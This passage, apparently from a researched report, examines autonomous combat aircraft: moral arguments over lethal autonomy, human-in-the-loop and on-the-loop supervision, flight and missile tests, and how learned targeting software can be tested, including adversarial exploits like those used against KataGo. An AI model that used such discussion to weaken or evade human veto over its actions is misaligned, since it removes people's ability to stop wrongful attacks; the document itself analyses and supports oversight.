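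They do find a smaller gap in responsibility, which they illustrate with a bridge. Engineers build it to a required standard, or "tolerance level", which an official checks. If a flood expected once in 300 years then destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money. A weapon that met a proper standard of reliability could likewise kill a civilian without anyone having done wrong. The moral question is then how much risk an air force may impose on people who never agreed to it.

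Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They argue that counting total deaths is not enough, using an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
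|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but F multiplies the risk to a million people by five for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think robotic weapons could resemble G, because one side's soldiers would face no danger and the other side's civilians would face less than before.

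These conditions do distinguish on-the-loop from out-of-the-loop autonomy. Suppose an ACP's software would wrongly attack five civilian aircraft in every 1,000 attacks. Suppose also that the supervising pilot has time to review 72% of attacks, as in the earlier worked example, and catches 60% of the errors among them. Supervision would then reduce wrong attacks from 5 to 2.84 per 1,000 (5 − 5 × 0.72 × 0.6). If crewed fighters would have made four such mistakes, only the supervised aircraft meets the first condition. If they would have made six, the aircraft meets it with or without supervision, but the second condition still requires supervision wherever it is feasible.

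The risk to civilians also depends on how often a force attacks, which tests don't measure. An air force with hundreds of cheap ACPs might make 3,000 attacks where crewed aircraft would have made 1,000. Even with half the error rate, the ACPs would then shoot down more civilian aircraft.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies to Sparrow differently, by granting that responsibility requires control and examining what the commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and in none in which she didn't. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether anyone there faces the risk of being attacked. She does not control whether the drone bombs a particular column, since in a similar situation it might have attacked another target or none.

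Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot determine which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A commander usually has better intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which a ranger dies. The leader must answer for taking the risk, even if it was reasonable and nobody should blame her.

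This reply makes someone answerable for every death but only partly explains each one. Sparrow believes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. A commander could tell them why she accepted a small risk of hitting the wrong people, but not why the aircraft selected their relative as a target. Relatives of people killed by a stray shell get much the same answer, so the partial explanation is a weak reason to treat an ACP differently from artillery. A pilot supervising on the loop can explain more if the link works and there is enough time to object, because the pilot can then stop the particular attack.

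Putting a person in the loop may not fully close the responsibility gap. Sparrow expected human approval only to postpone the problem, since faster combat and vulnerable data links would lead forces to abandon it. He also pointed to pilots who rely on software to turn sensor data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot who trusted it is to blame, even though the pilot made the final decision.

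Better records could make blame easier to assign. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can log what it evaluated and rejected. Such a log could show that a commander ignored a known fault, but it would not settle what the commander should have known. A detailed log also would not mean that anyone had time to stop the attack.

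### Dignity and the right reasons

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected in the early 2010s to machines deciding to kill even if they chose accurately. Their case can be put in three steps:

1. Before deliberately killing someone, an attacker owes them a human being's judgment that their death is justified.
2. Software can match a person to a target description, but it cannot understand what killing a person means.
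3. Killing someone whom software selected therefore wrongs them, even if a person would have made the same choice.

The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that AI systems care about nothing and can't recognise innocence or mercy, so they can at most follow non-moral stand-ins for moral rules.

The usual reply is that killing with missiles or artillery is no more respectful than killing with autonomous weapons. Gunners fire at map coordinates. A fighter pilot may shoot at a radar symbol 50 km away without knowing whether the person in the other cockpit is a volunteer or a conscript hoping to defect. If respect requires thinking about each victim as an individual, most modern air combat fails that standard, including attacks that a person approved one by one.

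Defenders can weaken the first step to require only that a person consider the particular target. Artillery fire at an observed position would meet this requirement, but an attack by an out-of-the-loop ACP would not. Most mines would also fail it, and Sparrow condemns them too, because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. This version is more plausible, but it doesn't justify human-on-the-loop aircraft in general. The software still selects the target, and a pilot's silence counts as consideration only if the pilot looked at the target and decided to let the attack go ahead. In the worked example, that happens in at most 72 of 100 attacks, and the rest are as objectionable as attacks by an aircraft with no supervisor.

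Dignity is also hard to defend as an absolute rule. If an unsupervised aircraft would kill one bystander where a crewed one would kill three, banning the unsupervised aircraft would result in two more deaths in order to avoid one undignified death. Most people in the danger area would presumably choose the lower risk. The argument is stronger if dignity is treated as a reason against using such aircraft that an air force must outweigh with other reasons. That would be hard over a crowded city, where the software's accuracy is uncertain.

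Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related case in 2015, in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons". They first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules that a machine could follow. Then they suppose that a machine somehow made no moral mistakes, and still object to it. Their comparison is a racist who enlists out of hatred but kills only legitimate targets. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, although his conduct would be no different from that of a decent soldier. The argument is:

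1. Something is morally wrong with a decision to kill if the one who makes it does not act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot act for the right ones.
3. There is therefore a reason against letting machines decide, though large enough benefits could outweigh it.

Michael Robillard rejects both this argument and the responsibility gap in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He thinks it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If it does not really decide, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it. He concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us", in a shorter version of the argument, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre.

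Robillard's objection is convincing for the kind of ACP that air forces are now building. The racist soldier is disturbing because he has bad reasons, but targeting software, like a torpedo, has no reasons at all. If the commander's reasons matter instead, it makes little difference whether the aircraft is supervised, because a commander can send out either kind for good or bad reasons.

This objection does not refute the claim about rules, but how strong the claim is depends on where the aircraft is flying. Miller gives the example of an order to shoot only armed "bipeds" in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. That rule would fail if a soldier surrendered or a civilian put on a blue coat. Over the open sea, a radar signature and a position inside a closed area are much better guides to whether an attack is permissible. Even there, an aircraft following such a rule might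 not recognise that a pilot was trying to defect.

### Could machines behave better than people?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known moral case in favour of autonomous weapons, notably in "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010). It runs:

1. A force should use whichever available means of fighting causes the fewest unlawful deaths.
2. Machines could eventually break the law of war less often than frightened, tired or angry people do.
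3. Once they can, using them is permissible and may even be a duty.

To support the second premise, Arkin cites a US Army mental health survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also discusses the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner, arguing that people under stress fit new information to the attack they already expect. The Vincennes example is more relevant to aircraft, because a fighter pilot is more likely to misread a radar track than to take revenge on civilians.

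Arkin also points out that a robot need not shoot first to save itself. An attritable ACP could fly closer to an unknown aircraft and wait for a better identification, at the risk of being shot down. This argument supports uncrewed aircraft much more than unsupervised ones, because the benefit comes from having no crew aboard, and the ACP could do this just as well with a person approving each attack.

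Arkin's comparison between machines and people also leaves out supervised machines. An on-the-loop supervisor who can only veto attacks cannot cause a wrongful one, but may stop a justified attack and leave an enemy free to kill. So even if Arkin is right about the software, protecting civilians is no reason to remove a working veto. Arguments for removing it have to rest on speed, lost communications or the military harm caused by mistaken vetoes.

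It is still unclear whether he is right about the software. Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question and note that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Horowitz (2016), who oversaw the update of the Pentagon's directive in 2023, wrote that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from one holding a stick still seemed to lie in the future. Software has improved greatly since then, but to compare it with people, an air force would need error rates for both from the places where it planned to fight.

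### When a supervisor only takes the blame

These arguments favour supervision only if the supervisor can do something useful. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. One was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the crew to handle a confusing emergency. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers.

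A pilot supervising eight ACPs would be in this position, with a heavier load than in the example where the pilot reviews 72% of attacks. If each aircraft raised a target every minute and each decision took 15 seconds, the pilot could consider at most half of the targets. If a target the pilot had not considered turned out to be an airliner, the mission orders would still name the pilot as the person who could have stopped the attack. The air force could then discipline the pilot without asking why it had assigned eight aircraft to one person, and the manufacturer could say that a human had been supervising. This would be unfair to the pilot and would not correct the cause of the error.

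Miller uses "autonomous" only for out-of-the-loop weapons, which he would prohibit, but he thinks some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable. He describes three types of on-the-loop supervision, which show where it starts to become nominal. In the first, the supervisor has enough time and information to make a reasonable judgment about every attack. In the second, too many attackers arrive at once for anyone to judge each one, but a person can decide whether the defence should start and can halt it at any point. In the third, a single attacker approaches with civilians nearby, and the supervisor could press the stop button but could not make an informed decision in time.

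The first type meets the concern about blame. The second can meet it if the force holds the supervisor accountable for starting or halting the engagement, but not for each shot. Miller warns that even with no civilians present, the software might mistake an ally's fighters for the enemy's. For the third type, he holds the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon responsible. He thinks its use could be justified only if failing to stop the attacker would kill a great many innocent people.

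Nobody makes an informed choice about the target with either this third type or the weapons Miller would ban. The third type differs only in that a supervisor who cannot judge the target may still see that the aircraft has left its area or is firing wildly, and can shut it down. That ability is worth having, but it is more a safety switch than a moral judgment, and a force should not describe it as human control over whom the aircraft kills.

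Miller also says it is very difficult to see why anyone would design an out-of-the-loop weapon when an on-the-loop one is possible. An obvious reason for air forces is that jamming or radio silence can prevent a human from supervising the aircraft. Miller would have to say either that air forces must give up missions under those conditions or that his prohibition has exceptions, and he does not discuss this choice.

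### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often respond to these problems by demanding "meaningful human control", meaning real and informed human influence over each use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that engineers and officials had no detailed theory of what this meant. They argued that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may have too little information or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

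They adapt a philosophical account of when people control their own actions, and set two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

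An ACP allowed ten minutes to attack one type of fighter over an empty sea could nearly meet the tracking condition with nobody in the loop. Few reasons to hold fire are likely to arise in that time, and engineers can program the aircraft to respond to most of them. The ACP in the earlier launcher case would fail the condition because, without a link, it could not respond when commanders cancelled the raid. An aircraft with a person in the loop could also fail if an overloaded pilot approved whatever the software had marked as hostile.

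Meeting the tracing condition depends more on training and organisation than on the radio link. If engineers changed the identification software without briefing the squadron, signing the order would not be enough for a commander to meet the condition, because the commander would not know what the aircraft could now do. With proper testing and briefing, the commander could meet it even for an aircraft that nobody can call back.

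The two conditions therefore don't match the boundary between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a stricter rule from Asaro, who would require a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, which would exclude on-the-loop aircraft as well. They contrast this with Roorda's view that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. A NATO member could accept either view and truthfully claim to support meaningful human control.

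An attack under this kind of control can still be wrong. An aircraft that carried out a commander's ruthless policy could meet both conditions, since it would be responding to the commander's reasons and the commander would answer for the result. Miller notes the same ambiguity in the word "meaningful", which can describe control that works or control that a responsible person uses well.

### What the public and officers think

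The most widely quoted poll is an Ipsos survey published in 2021 and commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos questioned about 19,000 adults online in 28 countries in late 2020. It told them that the UN was reviewing weapons that, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. 61% opposed their use, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure. Opposition was 55% in the United States, 56% in Britain, 68% in Germany and 73% in Türkiye. About two-thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

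Ipsos asked only about weapons with a human out of the loop, not about aircraft that a pilot could stop, so the poll is not evidence for or against supervised CCAs. The sponsor was campaigning for a ban, and online panels in some countries, including Türkiye, tend to be more urban and educated than the population. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinion in NATO countries considerably.

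Experiments suggest that many people would change their answer about autonomous weapons if they knew more about the circumstances. A 2013 American poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found 55% opposed and 26% in favour. Horowitz suspected that this was because the question gave no context, and tested this in "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate" (2016). In two survey experiments, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

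In "Algorithmic Aversion?", first published in 2023, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied what a large sample of Americans read about autonomous weapons to separate worries about accidents, responsibility and dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than weapons operated by a person. The researchers found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more opposed. Many people therefore seem to reason more like Arkin than like Asaro and Heyns, although the Ipsos respondents usually gave a moral principle when asked for their reasons.

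People also seem ready to assign blame in cases where Sparrow finds nobody responsible. James Igoe Walsh reported in "Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons" (2015) that Americans in a survey experiment still held political and military leaders accountable when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and held its designers partly responsible. This suggests that leaders could not easily escape public anger by blaming the software, but it does not refute Sparrow's claim that such blame would be unfair.

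Military officers' views matter because some of them would supervise these aircraft or send them out. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on factors such as human oversight, precision, and the protection of civilians and their own forces. He also found that officers could support adopting a weapon they did not trust. A commander in that position might order ACPs into combat because the enemy had them, while the pilots supervising the aircraft doubted the labels on their displays.

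Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and reappears in Additional Protocol I, provides that people in war remain protected by the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience requires. But a poll may measure self-interest as much as conscience if support for autonomous weapons rises when the question mentions danger to soldiers from the respondent's own country. Where answers depend on the software's accuracy, respondents are also relying on something they cannot check.

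A NATO government can use polls to judge whether its voters would accept a deployment and whether an ally might refuse to take part. Polls are poor evidence of whether the deployment would be right, partly because most respondents are not the people it would put at risk. Simpson and Müller argue that an air force must be able to justify the risk to the civilians who would live under its aircraft, but few surveys ask people to imagine themselves in that position. The Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian research group, did so in a 2015 online survey of about 1,000 volunteers from 54 countries. Of those surveyed, 71% would rather their own country fought with remotely operated weapons than with autonomous ones. When asked which they would rather be attacked by, 60% chose remotely operated weapons.

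## Flight and weapons tests of autonomous aircraft

Arkin's moral case for autonomous weapons depends on how often the software makes mistakes, as do the opinions of many survey respondents. Most flight tests by air forces and manufacturers have not measured this error rate.

A test can support the claim that software can fly and manoeuvre an aircraft, that it can attack and hit a known target, or that it can decide lawfully whom to attack. Deciding lawfully involves distinguishing a bomber from an airliner, recognising a surrender and weighing harm to civilians. Software might fly better than every human pilot and still be unable to identify whose aircraft it is chasing.

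### Dogfights from 2020 to 2024

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. Heron Systems, a small American company, won with a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error over a huge number of practice fights. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

Both sides could use only guns, and the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. The trials were good evidence that software could learn to manoeuvre in a simulation, but they did not test whether it could find or identify an enemy.

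DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. It flew 21 times under AI control between December 2022 and September 2023. In September it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired a weapon, and DARPA did not announce a winner. The X-62A had no radar, so its software used position data that the other aircraft transmitted. According to FlightGlobal (2026), the software that flew the X-62A was Hivemind, made by Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021.

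Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while software flew it against a crewed F-16. AP reported that after about an hour in the air, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The flight gave him good reason to trust the software's flying but almost none to trust its choice of targets, because there was only one opponent and everyone involved knew which aircraft it was.

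### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested air combat at longer range between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E fighter three times, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take over. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur used data from the Gripen E's own sensors, manoeuvred for a missile shot and signalled when to fire. The pilot did not launch a missile, and Saab published no score. Saab said the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes withheld command-and-control data.

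The Centaur tests are stronger evidence than the X-62A flights because Centaur did not need the opposing aircraft to report its position. They support the claim about flying and part of the claim about hitting a target, since timing a shot is one step in an attack. But the testers had assigned the Gripen D to play the enemy, so Centaur did not have to determine whether an unknown aircraft was hostile.

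### Missile hits by the Kızılelma and the MQ-28

Two uncrewed jets hit real targets in late 2025. One of them, the Kızılelma, made by the Turkish company Baykar, fired a Gökdoğan missile at a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea at the end of November. Baykar said the aircraft's own radar found and tracked the drone and that the missile hit it. Turkish F-16s flew nearby, and it is unclear who gave the order to fire.

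La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) reports that Boeing's MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a radar-guided AIM-120 missile in an Australian test on 9 December 2025. According to Boeing, the crew of an F/A-18F identified the target and an operator aboard an E-7A authorised the shot.

Both tests support the claim that an uncrewed jet can carry out an attack and hit its target. The Kızılelma relied less on outside help, because the MQ-28 could use target data from another aircraft. Neither test assessed target identification, because the testers supplied a drone as the target and kept other traffic away. In a summary of a live-fire test, apparently the MQ-28's, the Royal Australian Air Force claims the test proved that a semi-autonomous aircraft can "detect, decide, and strike at range". If so, "decide" is misleading, because people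 made the decisions.

### Sidekick and Hivemind on the American prototypes

The manufacturers of the US Air Force's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes run development tests, Edwards Air Force Base in California evaluates the aircraft independently, and an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada assesses how they would work in operations, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October.

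According to FlightGlobal, one set of software flies the aircraft and another handles its mission. At first, the mission software is to manage air-to-air weapons, receive instructions from crewed aircraft and send back sensor data. Collins Aerospace's mission software, Sidekick, first flew on the YFQ-42A on 12 February 2026, and Hivemind followed on the YFQ-44A on 24 February.

In *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, Oxford (2026) reports that one person on the ground controlled the YFQ-42A during a four-hour flight with Sidekick. He says the event paired the jet with crewed fighters, but he describes no human role other than the ground operator's. Shield AI said that Hivemind handled changes to its mission during flight and some "initial operational behaviours". Neither company reported an opponent or a weapon release.

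These flights support only the claim about flying. Ryan Bunge of Collins told FlightGlobal that work on Sidekick was then focused on flying and navigation and would soon move on to tactics. Later flights involved crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A flew alongside F-35s, but Newdick (2026) reported in September, in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, that the company was still working toward a true demonstration of teaming. By early December, according to Trevithick, a pilot had controlled an FQ-44, as the Air Force now calls the production aircraft, from the cockpit of an F-22.

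The programme also lost a YFQ-42A when it crashed in the California desert in 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that YFQ-42A flight tests stopped for a month.

### The American missile shots

The Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The test used secluded airspace and a "digital target", an enemy aircraft that exists only as data. According to the Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), testers first checked how the aircraft handled while carrying an inert missile, then confirmed in simulation that it followed an operator's commands precisely.

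Accounts differ on how much the software did before the shot. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) says that Anduril's Lattice software sought out the target and locked on to it before a supervisor on the ground gave the order. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described a smaller role for the software. According to the French translation of his statement in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), Lattice received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. His account is more plausible because the target was only data, which no sensor can detect.

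In November the YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120, also over the Mojave. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) stresses that the missile came from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep the aircraft hard to detect. The target was again digital, according to SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, earlier flights had checked that the aircraft followed operator commands. General Atomics did not say who ordered the launch.

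The two shots show that the prototypes can release a missile safely when a person orders it, but not that they can hit a target. An AIM-120 uses its own small radar in the last part of its flight, and in these tests that radar had no aircraft to find. The Turkish and Australian shots are therefore better evidence of the ability to hit a target, although the American tests may have produced useful data on the launch itself.

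Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapon release without human approval, although New Atlas and La Nouvelle Tribune both say that US rules do. In its July statement, the Air Force made a narrower promise about this programme, that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release one. This policy would keep a person in the loop, but it is much easier to change than a law.

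The release also says that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", which no radio link can guarantee. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says in the same release that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence by themselves "within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with constant command and control only if the pilot defines the specific target, not just an area and a type of aircraft.

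### The Navy's target drones

The US Navy has used a cheaper aircraft, the BQM-177A, which normally serves as a flying target. After a test of basic control in August 2025, Hivemind flew two of them at the Point Mugu range in California on 11 December. According to Southern Maryland News Net, a virtual F/A-18 ordered the pair to defend areas of airspace, and they responded when two simulated enemies tried to enter.

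The software flew real aircraft beyond the sight of the remote-control operator, but the enemies and the mission leader were simulated, so the software received the enemies' positions as data. The Navy reported no weapon release. The demonstration supports the claim about flying and shows that an aircraft can follow an order to guard an area. A Navy official called the drones "fully autonomous", which describes how they flew, not whether they had authority to attack.

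### Evidence for the three claims

In each of these tests, people had decided who the enemy was before the encounter began, so none of the tests is evidence that software can lawfully decide whom to attack.

| Test | Opponent or target | Source of target data | Who ordered a weapon release | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | F-16 pilot in a simulator | Exact positions from the simulator | No real weapon | Manoeuvring, in simulation only |
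| X-62A, 2023 and 2024 | Crewed F-16 | The opponent's own transmissions | No release | Flying |
| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | The Gripen E's sensors | No release | Flying and timing a shot |
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | Target drone | Its own radar | Unclear | Flying and hitting a target |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Target drone | Crewed F/A-18F | Operator aboard an E-7A | Flying and hitting a target |
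| BQM-177A, December 2025 | Two simulated aircraft | The simulation | No release | Flying |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, February 2026 | None reported | None reported | No release | Flying |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital target | A track that Lattice took in | Operator on the ground | Flying and releasing a missile |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital target | Not public | A human operator, under programme policy | Flying and releasing a missile |

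Testing whether the software can choose targets lawfully would require a different kind of test. The aircraft would have to encounter airliners, friendly fighters, enemy fighters and aircraft that are hard to classify, none of them identified in advance. Some pilots would signal surrender, and the orders would change during the flight. Testers would score both the attacks that the software proposed and those it correctly withheld.

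An air force could test how well the software identifies other aircraft without firing a missile. It could run the software aboard crewed fighters on ordinary flights, with no connection to the weapons, and compare its labels with what the other aircraft turned out to be. This could produce thousands of results and would require some computing equipment and a lot of record-keeping. It would not test the software's judgments about proportionality.

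### The American choice of aircraft and software

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A into production. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the service expects to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. Trevithick reports that by December the service planned to have at least 500 by 2032.

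The Air Force ordered production of the FQ-42 and FQ-44 four months early, while development was still under way, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). Neither prototype had yet fired a missile. There is a reasonable case for ordering early, since early production aircraft can join the tests. But once factories are building the aircraft, it is harder to change the design in response to a bad result.

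The service has not yet chosen the mission software. It put six companies in a six-year pool and picked Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. It plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027 but may license software from any of the six at any time. A supplier receives its full licence fee only if its software provides a useful combat capability.

The software can move between aircraft because the government owns the architecture that connects the two. This makes the Air Force less dependent on one company and lets it replace bad software quickly. However, an aircraft in service may run different software from the one used in a well-known test. Lattice handled the YFQ-44A's missile shot in July, while Hivemind controlled the February flight on the same type. If the Air Force chose Hivemind, the missile shot would still be good evidence about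 the airframe and launcher, but much weaker evidence about the software in service.

### Why learned software is hard to test

An engineer can inspect a written rule, such as "do not fire outside this area". Software that learns from examples stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and list every situation in which the software will fail. Testers therefore have to infer its reliability largely from how it behaves.

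The number of trials they need depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If software wrongly labels an aircraft with probability *p*, and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* encounters is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system mislabels 1 in 1,000 encounters, it has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 3,000. Testers who saw 3,000 correct labels in a row could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below 1 in 1,000. If they saw one mistake, they would need about 4,750 encounters for the same confidence. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. By the same standard, a hit in a single missile test rules out only a hit rate below 5%.

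Even 3,000 encounters can miss rare situations. If an airliner with a failed identification transponder appears once in every 2,000 encounters, there is about a 22% chance that 3,000 random encounters would include none. Testers can stage this situation instead. If the software labelled 300 such airliners correctly, they could be fairly confident that it got fewer than 1% of them wrong, which would mean fewer than one wrong label from this situation in every 200,000 encounters. However, testers can stage only situations that somebody has thought of. The estimate also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated flights over one desert with the same few aircraft would not be.

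Simulation makes large numbers of tests affordable. Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Cropsey, the acquisition officer who warned about pilots' workload, told the same conference that he wants "the trials and the errors" to happen in virtual space before they put people at risk. Simulation works well for flying because engineers understand the physics of flight and can check their predictions in the air. It is less reliable for identifying targets, because the result depends on odd reflections, damaged equipment and human behaviour that programmers may not have included.

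An enemy will also look for weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, and these can be large. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to defeat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although it did not play Go well in general. Human experts could also learn to beat KataGo the same way.

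An enemy can watch how CCAs react in early battles, recover wreckage, and try decoys or false signals until something works, although it cannot play millions of practice games against a secret aircraft as it could against a Go program. Tests against cooperative targets provide little evidence of how the software would handle such an enemy. An air force needs a team that tries to make the software fail, both before and after the aircraft enters service. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an adaptive enemy but does not specify how inventive the testers must be.

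Software updates add to the testing required. During the X-62A's 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which shows how fast a good test team can fix problems. But retraining a learned system to correct one mistake can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well, and the earlier 3,000 encounters tested only the old version. A large enough change requires repeating the senior review before fielding, but even a small software change can greatly alter what the system attacks.

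Testers can replay recorded encounters through each new software version overnight and compare the results, which is much cheaper than flying them again. This catches old mistakes that return, but it may miss new ones that the recordings do not contain. An air force could also keep the software that selects targets fixed for longer than the software that flies the aircraft. This would give it a steadier record of errors but slow its response when an enemy adapted.

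### The Government Accountability Office survey

The Pentagon's capacity to do all this is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report of 14 October 2026 offers limited evidence. Six of the ten officials it surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. Careful testing should find risks, so these findings may be less worrying than if the other four officials' teams had not looked for any.

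The survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 AI uses across the department that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports for February 2026. GAO selected one project from each of ten parts of the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the finding that four of the ten had requirements out of line with the department's tenets would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%. It is also unclear whether the CCA programme has such gaps.

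GAO's department-wide findings do not depend on those ten answers. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the services and agencies share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

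Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that good testing also helps operators learn a system's strengths and limits. For example, a pilot who knows that the software often mislabels aircraft seen from behind can check those cases first. Without test results, the pilot has no basis for trusting some labels more than others.

In a January speech that KJZZ quotes, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill its oversight posts and give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

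## Experiments on people supervising automated weapons

Flight tests have not shown how often autonomous aircraft would choose the wrong target, so an air force that promises human control relies on the supervisor to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have studied people in that role for more than twenty years, mostly in simulators and online surveys. Supervisors catch errors, but they miss more when they are busy or when the software is nearly always right.

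### Approval and veto in the simulator

In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared manual control with laboratory versions of "in the loop" control (management by consent, or approval) and "on the loop" control (management by exception, or veto). Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for others, and nobody told them which. People performed better with management by consent than with management by exception or manual control.

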